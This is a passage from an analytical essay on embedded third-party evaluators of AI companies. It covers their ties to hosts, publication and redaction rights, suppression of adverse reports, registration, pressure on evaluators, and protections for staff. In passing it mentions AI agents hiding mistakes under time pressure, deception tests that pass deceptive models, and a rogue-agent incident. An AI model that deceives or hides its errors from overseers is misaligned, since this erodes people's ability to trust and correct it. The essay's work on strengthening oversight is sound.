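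Embedded evaluators can at least disclose their friendships. Each could tell their own organisation which of the host's staff they have lived with, dated or worked closely with, and the organisation could keep them away from those people's work. The public needs to know only how many people had such ties and what the organisation did about them, not their names.

Shared beliefs are harder to handle. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophe. Many people at the AI companies have moved in the same circles. This doesn't obviously make evaluators lenient, since people who fear catastrophe may be harsher on a company than an accountant would be. Few others learned to do this work before it became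 popular.

The shared outlook probably has more effect on which questions evaluators ask. OpenAI says its pilots examine model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Those are important subjects, but an evaluator from hospital safety might have started with fatigue among the people who answer alerts at night. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose staff know what it is like to be affected by a rogue agent. A company that hosts other developers' models has its own interests, and it too will employ people with friends at Anthropic. But its staff are less likely to share all of METR's assumptions. A reviewer from outside AI, with a technical colleague to explain the logs, would share even fewer.

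## How publication rights affect what readers can conclude

A colleague with clearance can reread the raw incident records and correct an evaluator who has come to think like the host, but the public can read only what the evaluator publishes, and the host usually has some say over that. Some control is unavoidable, because an evaluator with access close to an employee's will learn things that would help a thief or a competitor, and no company would admit outsiders who could publish all of it. But the host can use the same control to remove the evidence for an unwelcome finding, or the finding itself. Readers who don't know how much control the host had can't tell how much a mild report should reassure them.

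### Four kinds of control

Suppose an evaluator's draft contains this finding: "Staff took a median of nine hours to review serious alerts in October, because only three people do this work."

If the host may correct only factual errors, it can point out that a team has four people when the evaluator's draft gives a different number. The evaluator then checks the rota, corrects the number and leaves the rest of the draft unchanged.

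Under a narrow redaction right, the host can remove only the kinds of information that the agreement lists beforehand, such as customers' names or details that would help an intruder. The sentence contains no such information, so it would appear in full.

A right to redact anything non-public is far broader, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. The host could remove both the nine hours and the three people, leaving only the sentence "We have concerns about how quickly staff review alerts."

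A host with a veto can stop publication altogether. It may never need to use the veto, because an evaluator who knows about it may soften a draft's wording before sending it to the host.

METR has worked under several kinds of publication terms, sometimes with the same company. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 before METR could post it. Sato, who worked on that evaluation, later listed what METR had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. The removals did not affect METR's conclusions. For its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. The summary appeared in Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model.

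| METR's report | Host's control over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | METR removed details that didn't affect its conclusions |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic could edit it | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto it or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
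| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

As the table shows, press reports about a "veto" can seem to contradict one another because they describe different arrangements. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported on 23 October that Anthropic had no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. Three days earlier, Jurkovic and colleagues had published a review whose publication Anthropic could veto. But they had begun that work before Anthropic announced its new arrangement on 15 October, and they expected different terms in future. Anthropic's announcement said that METR "will publish the results of its risk assessments", and the terms METR described in November include redaction but no veto. So the headline fits the new arrangement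 as both parties describe it, but it would have been wrong about the old one.

A company with no veto over publication can still have nearly the same power if its right to redact non-public information covers the evaluator's conclusions, which are themselves non-public until they are published. An agreement should therefore explicitly exempt conclusions from redaction.

OpenAI's November pilots partly restrict publication by subject. Transluce can't publish results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Apollo Research needs confirmation before it can publish what employees say. As with a narrow redaction right, everyone knows beforehand what kind of material is restricted. But the internal models are a large category, and nobody outside OpenAI can test them independently.

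Of the September proposals, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter went furthest by calling for evaluators to have full editorial control. That rules out a host's right to veto or edit a report but is compatible with a narrow right to redact. A broad redaction right could leave evaluators free to reach their own conclusions but unable to explain them. OpenAI's principles from the same month, as Constantin reported them, gave the company time to fix problems evaluators found before the findings were published. This can delay a report without changing its text, though a report published after the fix will sound less alarming.

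Editing is harder to judge than redaction because it leaves no visible gap. METR could have refused to sign the Mythos summary, but readers of the final version can't tell which sentences came from METR. An earlier review shows a better way to handle a host's comments. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report. The first judged the section as METR had received it, and the second allowed for changes that Anthropic was expected to make. METR recommended the first version to readers and explained the differences in an appendix. In that version, METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It had also caught the company counting a missing survey answer as a negative one.

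### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the best available test of a right to redact anything non-public. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team worked on the study for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing roughly 15 employees and reviewing staff surveys, data on staffing and computing power, and the performance of released and unreleased models. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

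METR could state its main conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Lorica reports that METR was confident this wasn't explained by faster growth in computing power, and that it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

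The published figures leave a lot of room for doubt. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the other evidence that persuaded METR. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of various bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to rely largely on trust in accepting METR's claim that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration.

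Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential details because they could help other AI developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because if the danger is that AI research speeds up beyond anyone's control, publishing instructions for speeding it up would add to that danger. But a company that cared only about staying ahead of its rivals would have redacted much the same material and could have given the same reason. It might help to ask whether a passage would teach a competitor how to do something or only show that it is happening. For example, the details of a faster training method should stay secret, but the share of experiments that agents now run without help may not need to.

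METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction right and to say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table and the notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, though METR found that it couldn't describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they hid.

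Such a table shows readers which conclusions are supported by public evidence and which depend on METR's word. It is less clear how the redacted evidence should affect readers' opinions. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that this evidence makes the case for acceleration stronger. That may be so, but METR found much of it ambiguous, so readers shouldn't count it as further support for the published conclusion.

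The work also produced a finding that no one could have reached from public documents. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

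The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was well below the threshold. An evaluator could correct that impression only if it had read both versions and was free to describe the difference. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see the private version.

Few people will read a table of missing evidence, even a good one. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, but omits the qualification about well-defined tasks. A caveat in a separate section is even easier to omit. An evaluator can make this less likely by putting the most important limit in the same sentence as the conclusion, for example "We found no obvious bottlenecks, though Anthropic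 redacted much of our evidence on this."

### How METR judged earlier redactions

METR had previously judged redactions in more detail, when Anthropic was redacting its own reports and METR had read the full text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers a version of the report from March 2026, used four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
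- Justification: whether METR agreed with the company's stated reasons.
- Balance: whether the redactions struck a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether anything redacted mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought the intellectual property labels were appropriate on the whole, although one of those four passages was only commercially sensitive. For the fifth, METR would have added operational security to the label. METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though part of one passage could have been published with little downside. The redacted information had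 little influence on METR's conclusions.

The November redactions look quite different by these criteria. They were extensive, and METR said they covered evidence that mattered. The rights METR listed in November cover scope and materiality, but not whether the host's reasons were good or whether it had struck a fair balance. In March METR could tell readers that a label was slightly wrong, whereas in November it quoted Anthropic's reason. Evaluators should ask for the right to comment on both the host's reasons and the balance it struck, because the reasons are hard for anyone else to check.

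A host can sometimes replace a redacted passage with a less sensitive one, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes for an earlier report. Anthropic had redacted how it ruled out dramatic differences in ability between certain models, and METR recommended a public summary because its own view partly depended on that information. The final report said that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the increase in computing power behind the newer model, adjusted for better algorithms. The estimate itself stayed secret, which METR thought was right. In November's case, a rounded figure or a range might have replaced some of the missing evidence.

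Reports can also leave out information without marking the omission. In the March review, METR said that Anthropic had privately shared information that wasn't in the company's report, and that METR had not reviewed whether it was appropriate to leave out each piece. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a non-public supplement that included some results of internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers won't think to ask about a document that the report never mentions, as they might about a visible redaction. An evaluator's statement on missing evidence should therefore cover everything non-public that influenced its conclusions, whether or not the host redacted it.

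### What a clean report is worth

An invented example shows how much information readers can lose when a host suppresses bad news, even if every published word is true. Suppose that 20% of AI systems have a serious flaw. An evaluator finds the flaw 70% of the time when there is one, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there isn't. In 1,000 evaluations, 200 systems have the flaw and 800 don't. The evaluator reports a flaw in 140 of the first group and 40 of the second. The other 820 systems get clean reports, but 60 of them have the flaw. The chance of a serious flaw after a clean report is therefore 60/820, or about 7%, down from 20%.

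Now suppose that the host suppresses 60% of adverse reports, and that readers take silence as good news.

| What happened | Flawed systems | Sound systems | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean report | 60 | 760 | 7% |
| Adverse report, published | 56 | 16 | 78% |
| Adverse report, suppressed | 84 | 24 | 78% |
| Clean or suppressed, and readers can't tell which | 144 | 784 | 16% |

Readers who hear no bad news should now put the chance of a flaw at about 16%, hardly lower than before the evaluation. If they don't know about the suppression, they will still put it at 7%.

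In general, let $\pi$ be the prior chance of a flaw, $d$ the detection rate, $a$ the false-alarm rate and $s$ the share of adverse reports that the host suppresses. Then

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{no bad news}) = \frac{\pi[1-d(1-s)]}{\pi[1-d(1-s)]+(1-\pi)[1-a(1-s)]}.$$

With $s = 0$, this is 0.06/0.82, or 7.3%. With $s = 0.6$, it is 0.144/0.928, or 15.5%. If the host suppresses everything, $s = 1$ and the result is $\pi$, so readers learn nothing from the evaluation.

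Now let the evaluator announce that the host has blocked a report, without revealing anything in it. Readers can then separate the clean reports from the suppressed ones. A clean report again means 7%. For a blocked report, the chance of a flaw is

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{blocked}) = \frac{\pi d s}{\pi d s+(1-\pi)as} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)a} = 78\%.$$

The suppression rate cancels out, so readers can learn as much about whether a flaw exists from knowing that the report was blocked as they could have from the adverse report itself. They still don't know what the flaw is. But the host no longer gains much by hiding the report, and may prefer to publish it and explain itself.

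Real hosts sometimes block reports for innocent reasons, such as protecting a secret that the evaluator can't avoid revealing. If the host in the example also blocks one clean report in ten, 190 of the 1,000 evaluations end in a block, and 90 of those involve a flawed system. A block then implies a 47% chance of a flaw, which is still more than twice the starting figure but much less damning than if the host blocked no clean reports. This is one reason for the evaluator to say what kind of problem held up the report.

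Secrecy also hurts honest hosts. A company whose system is sound would like its clean report to lower the public's estimate to 7%. If readers know that companies can suppress bad reports, the clean report will lower their estimate only to 16%, however well the company has behaved. The company can fix this by giving up its power to suppress reports.

Redacting the evidence for a published conclusion has a similar effect. Suppose the clean report appears, but readers can't see how the evaluator reached its verdict, so they doubt it had more than a 40% chance of catching a flaw. The report then lowers their estimate of the chance of a flaw only to about 14%, even if the evaluator was as good as before.

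In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a broader case for publishing evidence as well as verdicts. Cotra accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie outright, but argues that they shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence lets outsiders tell a competent evaluator from a merely friendly one. Cotra concedes that secrecy and limited staff time prevent perfect openness. Even the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, which included an appendix on method, didn't publish the prompts or the code.

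Cotra also wants companies to learn from each other's safety work through these reports, which conflicts with Anthropic's reason for its redactions. A detailed account of research practices could help rivals train safer models, but it could also help them train more powerful ones sooner. But knowing how a company handles alerts doesn't speed competitors up much, so a host has a weaker case for redacting that than for redacting data on training.

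### What happened to drug trials

Medical researchers often sign agreements that give a drug company some say over publication. In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues (2016) compared the terms of those agreements with what readers later learned about them. They examined the protocols, or detailed plans, of 647 randomised trials with industry involvement that ethics committees had approved between 2000 and 2003.

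Of these protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of them, or 86%, the company had the right to disapprove the manuscript or at least to review it. Another 39 placed no constraints on publication, and the other 24 referred to separate documents that the researchers couldn't obtain. The 86% includes both companies that could block a paper and companies that could only review it, so it doesn't show how common a veto was.

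Of the 268 published trials whose agreements the researchers could read, 197 had articles that didn't mention the agreement. In 25 cases, the authors' statements suggested that they had been free to publish, but the protocol documented restrictions in 18 of them. The authors may have forgotten the clause, or thought it irrelevant because the company never used it, but readers who relied on their statements would usually have been wrong about whether restrictions existed.

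METR does much better than this, because it describes the host's rights even when the host didn't use them. But Kasenda and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators should quote the publication clause rather than paraphrase it. Quoting a sentence or two of the contract would rarely reveal a secret, and it would have settled the confusion over the veto in October.

A researcher who measures ten outcomes and reports only the best one can make a useless drug look good, even if nobody suppresses a paper. Trial registration addresses this by requiring the researcher to name the main outcome publicly beforehand.

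Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that a US government institute funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 did. Around 2000, researchers began to register such trials and declare their main outcomes in advance. In 12 of the later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which they might have reported as the main result if they had not already declared a different one.

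Registration may not explain all of the fall from 57% to 8%, because this was a comparison of two periods rather than an experiment. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, so a new drug had less room to do better, and researchers may already have tested the most promising ideas. Still, the drop is large enough to make it hard to trust a body of favourable results when researchers could choose which outcome to report afterwards.

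### Registering an open-ended investigation

An embedded evaluator who follows up on whatever looks strange can't name one main outcome in advance. Cotra argues that outside investigators should largely form hypotheses and find creative ways to test them, because companies' current safety claims are mostly too vague to verify. If evaluators had to register a fixed question and answer only that, they would lose much of the benefit of being embedded. But most parts of a trial's registration don't depend on a fixed question.

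| What a trial registers | Use in an open-ended investigation |
|---|---|
| The study's existence, who runs it and who pays | Register it unchanged |
| Start and end dates | Register them, with a note of any extension |
| The main outcome | List the opening questions and the host's claims under examination |
| The analysis plan | Register it for each formal test, once the evaluator has designed it |
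| Dated changes to the entry | Keep them, since there will be many more |

The first row may be the most valuable, because people can't notice that a report is missing if they never heard of the investigation. The last row lets readers follow how the investigation changed, as action researchers recommend.

To illustrate the fourth row, suppose an evaluator has 2,000 transcripts of agents at work and sets 1,000 aside unread. While exploring the others, the evaluator notices that agents seem to hide mistakes more often when they are short of time. The evaluator writes down what counts as hiding a mistake, what counts as being short of time, and how large a difference would matter, and registers these before opening the unread transcripts. If the pattern appears there too, that is much stronger evidence than the original observation. If the behaviour is so rare that the evaluator needs every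 transcript to find a single case, this method won't work, and the report should describe the finding as exploratory.

A public plan would let the host see what the evaluator is about to measure. The evaluator can avoid this by depositing the detailed plan with a third party, such as a university library, which records the date and releases the plan with the report. Only the broad questions need to be public from the start.

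### Announcements, deadlines and stated limits

Announcing an engagement in advance lets readers draw conclusions if no report appears. In the invented example, a reader who knows that an evaluation took place and that its report is overdue can suspect that the company blocked publication, even if the agreement forbids the evaluator to say so. Anthropic and OpenAI have already announced their main embedded evaluators, but they would have to announce small engagements too. Otherwise, a company could commission five reviews without announcing them and tell the public only about the two that went well.

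Announcing an engagement also gives the host good publicity before the evaluators have found anything. This is a drawback, but a modest one if the announcement includes the report's due date, since journalists then know when to ask for it. Some engagements will end early for ordinary reasons, such as an evaluator's illness, and a short public notice can keep readers from assuming a worse explanation.

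A due date does little to keep a report timely if the host can spend months deciding what to redact. On 5 November, METR published its verdict on the models that Anthropic had 16 weeks earlier, on 15 July. Most of that time probably went into the assessment. But if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, two more months of negotiation over wording would make such a verdict mainly of historical interest.

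The agreement should therefore set a deadline for redactions and let the evaluator publish if the host misses it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Most companies meet the deadline, partly because they know the team will publish anyway. Deadlines work badly without such a consequence. American law requires the sponsors of many drug trials to post their results within a year of finishing, but Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) found that only 41% of the 4,209 trials they checked met the deadline.

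Ninety days is too long to delay most findings about a frontier model. Two or three weeks should be enough for a host to mark secrets in a report, particularly if the evaluator sends sections as they are ready. A flaw that outsiders could exploit needs an exception. The evaluator could report on time that the flaw exists and how serious it is, then withhold the details until the host fixes it or a second fixed date arrives, whichever comes first.

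Statements on whether redactions matter take little effort to write and are surprisingly informative. In its report on risks inside four companies in early 2026, METR wrote that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. In November it wrote nearly the opposite about Anthropic. Readers can put more weight on the statement about the four companies because METR has shown it is willing to write otherwise.

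An evaluator's statement about what the host removed would be more useful if it addressed each conclusion separately, since one may have full public support while another depends almost entirely on the removed material. The evaluator could also say whether the missing evidence would make most readers more or less worried, though in some cases the answer might reveal the secret. Outsiders can't check any of this, so it helps if the agreement also lets someone with no stake in the report, such as a government body, read the full version in private.

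The evaluator's right to describe its own limits matters most when a host behaves badly, and it burdens a well-behaved host very little. Jurkovic and colleagues told readers that their October review was relatively lightweight, which seems unlikely to reveal any legitimate secret. The description should cover what the evaluator asked for and didn't get, what rights the host had over the text, and which of those rights it used. The host should not be able to redact any of this description.

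Some hosts will worry that an evaluator could use such a statement to hint at what they removed. The two sides can address this by agreeing on the wording before the work starts, when neither knows what the evaluator will find. The agreement might include a sentence such as "The host removed evidence on which this conclusion significantly depends", and another for a report that the host has blocked entirely. The evaluator could then publish either sentence without asking permission.

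## What happens when evaluators bring unwelcome findings

An evaluator with the right to announce that a host has blocked a report must still be willing to use that right. By that stage, several people have usually handled the finding, and any of them could have softened or delayed it without vetoing or redacting anything.

### From the evaluator's desk to the board

Suppose an evaluator discovers, in the fourth week of a six-week stay, that one of the host's deception tests passes models that deceive. The host used that test to approve a model it plans to release next month.

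1. The evaluator tells the host's point of contact, who asks for more examples. This is a fair request, and it takes a week.
2. The team that built the test explains that a better version is nearly ready. The evaluator starts to call the flaw a "known limitation".
3. The evaluator's director, who is negotiating a longer engagement with the same host, reads the draft and asks whether the opening has to be so blunt.
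4. The host's lawyers want time to fix the test before publication, which OpenAI's September principles allow, as Constantin reported.
5. An executive decides not to postpone the release, having heard about the flaw only in two lines of an update from the team that built the test.
6. The board's safety committee reads the full finding a month after the release.

Nobody in this example lied or made a threat, and most of the requests were reasonable. The worst failure came at the fifth step, because the executive was the only person who could have acted in time. Apollo Research warned in September that embedded evaluation might achieve little if findings had little influence on development decisions. If the evaluator had insisted on the blunt version, the host could have narrowed the evaluator's access, declined to invite the organisation back, disciplined an engineer who had helped, or sued.

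Michael Morris and Brenda Clark surveyed programme evaluators in the American Evaluation Association for *You Want Me to Do WHAT?* (2013), and 42% of respondents said that someone had pressed them to misrepresent findings. About 70% of that group had been pressed more than once. The pressure came most often from whoever had commissioned the evaluation, who typically wanted the results to look better than the evidence warranted. It usually came when the evaluator was reporting results, rather than during study design or data collection.

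The 42% covers whole careers, and people who had run into trouble may have been more likely to respond, so it isn't the chance that any one evaluation will run into trouble. But most respondents were evaluating programmes in areas like education and health, where much less money is at stake than in the release of a frontier model.

For AI evaluators, the survey's most useful finding is about timing. Their agreements give the host an advance copy of the report, which creates a period when this kind of pressure is most likely. A simple precaution is to accept comments on the draft only in writing and to keep them. Someone who would suggest a softer tone in conversation may hesitate to do so in a message that a board committee could read later. Requiring written comments won't prevent pressure from the evaluator's own director, but a right to attach a signed dissent would help more with that.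 The AI Evaluator Forum already wants companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's.

### Boeing's authorised representatives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturers. At Boeing these employees are called authorised representatives. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests when they check a design. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated how the aircraft had passed certification and published its final report in September 2020.

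The committee obtained the results of a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, not how often pressure changed a decision. The committee also found cases in which representatives knew something important that the FAA didn't. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the flight-control software later involved in both crashes, activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

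Concerns that reached the regulator could still be rejected there. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical specialists after Boeing objected to what the specialists wanted.

Boeing set its representatives' salaries and could dismiss them. A host has no such power over outside evaluators, so the 39% figure is a poor guide to how much pressure METR's staff will feel at Anthropic. But the representatives had legal authority that no embedded evaluator has. Boeing needed their approval to certify an aircraft, and they could take concerns to a government agency. Anthropic can release a model even if METR thinks it is unsafe.

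The host's employees who help an evaluator are the people most like Boeing's representatives. They depend on the host for their pay, but unlike the representatives, they have no formal duty to a regulator that they can cite when a manager objects.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

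OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they disputed this in a letter published on 8 October, the company replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose details or link the dismissals to METR.

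The connection with METR therefore rests on press reports and on Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and the letter said he was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three also denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a news site.

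Outsiders can't tell who is right. The differing explanations could mean that one investigation uncovered several real violations, or that the company was looking for reasons to remove three people. OpenAI may be keeping the details private for ordinary legal reasons, and any company must be able to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets, even to an evaluator the company invited.

Whoever is right, an engineer at OpenAI who wants to tell METR about a problem can't learn from the company's statements what Korbak did wrong, so the safest course is to repeat only what is already in approved documents. OpenAI could fix this by publishing the rule without discussing the three people.

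In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect staff from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith, and expects them to use the channels set out in the policy. OpenAI has said these include managers, human resources, the compliance and legal teams, and an anonymous line open since 2024, and it accepts that employees may also report to government agencies. A chat with an embedded evaluator isn't obviously any of these, so the engineer can't be sure that the promise applies.

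The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI hasn't ended METR's work, since METR is among the assessors it announced in November. The narrow access in those pilots is consistent with the fear about reduced access, though OpenAI might have offered the same terms anyway.

Their letter went to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, among other bodies, according to a TechCrunch report of 8 October relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). That committee also hears Transluce's complaints if nobody else at OpenAI resolves them.

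### What a company has reason to fear

A host that resists these safeguards may have something to hide, but it may also be following sound legal advice. Charnock and colleagues list developers' worry that evaluators will uncover improprieties and so create legal risk. The best example of this comes from a bank.

In 2019 a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One. The bank's law firm hired Mandiant, a security company, to find out how. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. Capital One argued that the report was confidential because its lawyers had commissioned it to prepare for litigation, but in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work, had first paid for the investigation from a budget for business expenses, and had given the report to about 50 employees, four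 regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report if nobody had sued.

An embedded evaluator's report would be even harder to keep out of court, because it is meant from the start to serve safety and inform the public. Redacting the public version doesn't help much, since a plaintiff can ask for the full one, along with drafts and interview notes. A careless line in an evaluator's notebook, such as "they've known about this since May", could cost a host a lot of money, even if the evaluator had misunderstood.

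*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, 2023) describes how companies respond to this risk, drawing on interviews with more than 60 people. Lawyers often told breach investigators to leave out recommendations or to write no report at all. The company then had less to hand over in court, but also less information for repairing its defences. An AI developer worried about the same risk could easily ask its evaluators to deliver bad news only by phone.

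An agreement can reduce the host's risk without going that far. It can specify which notes the evaluator keeps and for how long, and require the evaluator to tell the host about a subpoena in time for the host to object. Evaluators can also record what they observed separately from their guesses about who was to blame. But nobody may destroy records once a lawsuit is expected, and a contract can't bind a court. Stronger protection requires legislation. American law, for example, keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so airlines have less reason to fear what its investigators write.

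### Protecting evaluators from lawsuits and lost work

Each of the main safeguards depends on someone who could refuse it or quietly make it useless.

| Safeguard | Who could block it |
|---|---|
| A promise not to sue over good-faith work | The host, by refusing or by defining good faith narrowly |
| Preserved whistleblowing rights | The host, through broad confidentiality terms, and an evaluation organisation that signs them |
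| Funding that survives a bad report | Donors, or a developer that leaves a shared fund |
| Confidential interviews | The host, by approving who may talk, or a court that orders the notes released |
| A named executive who must answer | The chief executive, who can overrule or replace that person |
| Direct access to the board | Managers who control the board's agenda, or board members who don't want to know |
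| Reports to government | The host, through confidentiality terms, or an agency without the staff or power to act |

A company can silence someone by threatening a lawsuit, even one it would lose. In 1996 Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist in Toronto, concluded that a drug she was testing with funding from its manufacturer, Apotex, was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex ended the trials and threatened legal action if she told the patients. An independent inquiry later found that her hospital and university had not supported her effectively. So a host company's promise not to sue should name the individual evaluators as well as their organisation, and that organisation should promise to pay for their defence.

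Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a similar commitment in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts for doing so. For embedded evaluators, the second promise would also need to cover their building access and work laptops. The host still needs protection from someone who copies model weights and calls it research, so the agreement has to define good faith. A workable definition might cover anyone who stays within the agreed methods and follows the security rules. An arbitrator could settle disputes, since the promises would offer little protection if the host judged good faith itself.

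Whistleblowing rights have gaps that a contract could fill. Federal law gives anyone immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and a faulty test for deception may be legal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers dangers as well as violations. It protects a developer's own safety staff if they report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It probably doesn't protect embedded evaluators, because they work for another organization. It apparently doesn't protect an engineer who tells METR instead of the attorney general, either. The agreement should permit evaluators to report serious dangers to the authorities even if no one has broken the law.

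Being invited back matters more than secure funding to an evaluator that the host doesn't pay, such as Transluce. If OpenAI signed the terms of Transluce's planned 2027 assessment before reading the first report, Transluce couldn't lose that assessment over a harsh report. Signing early would cost no money, though OpenAI may prefer to see how the pilot goes first.

### Protecting the staff who talk

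The employee-discussion terms in OpenAI's pilots make confidential interviews difficult. NPR reported that Apollo Research must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list. An unlisted employee who is worried about their manager therefore has to let the company know they want to talk. The attestation rule that Mowshowitz quotes adds a second risk, since Apollo presumably has to tell OpenAI what the claim is when it asks for confirmation. If only three people could have known it, OpenAI will quickly work out who talked.

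OpenAI understandably wants to control these conversations, since an employee could reveal a secret unrelated to the assessment. But it could protect its secrets by listing off-limits subjects and letting anyone discuss the rest. Even under the current terms, Apollo can protect its sources by looking for the same fact in logs or documents before it asks for an attestation. If it still has to ask, it can put several claims from different sources in one request.

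Meeting everyone on a team is another way to hide who said what. If an evaluator talks to all 30 members for 20 minutes each, the interviews take ten hours, and nobody can identify a source from who was interviewed. Taking the notes on paper and locking them in a cabinet on the premises would keep them from thieves and managers, but a court could still order them handed over.

Some questions are too risky to answer even in private. For these, survey researchers sometimes use randomised response, a method that Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In a simple version, an evaluator asks 60 employees whether a manager has ever pressed them to close an alert without reading it. Each tosses a coin out of sight, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what any one "yes" means. If a share $\lambda$ of the group answers "yes", the estimated share who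 have really experienced the pressure is

$$2\lambda - 1.$$

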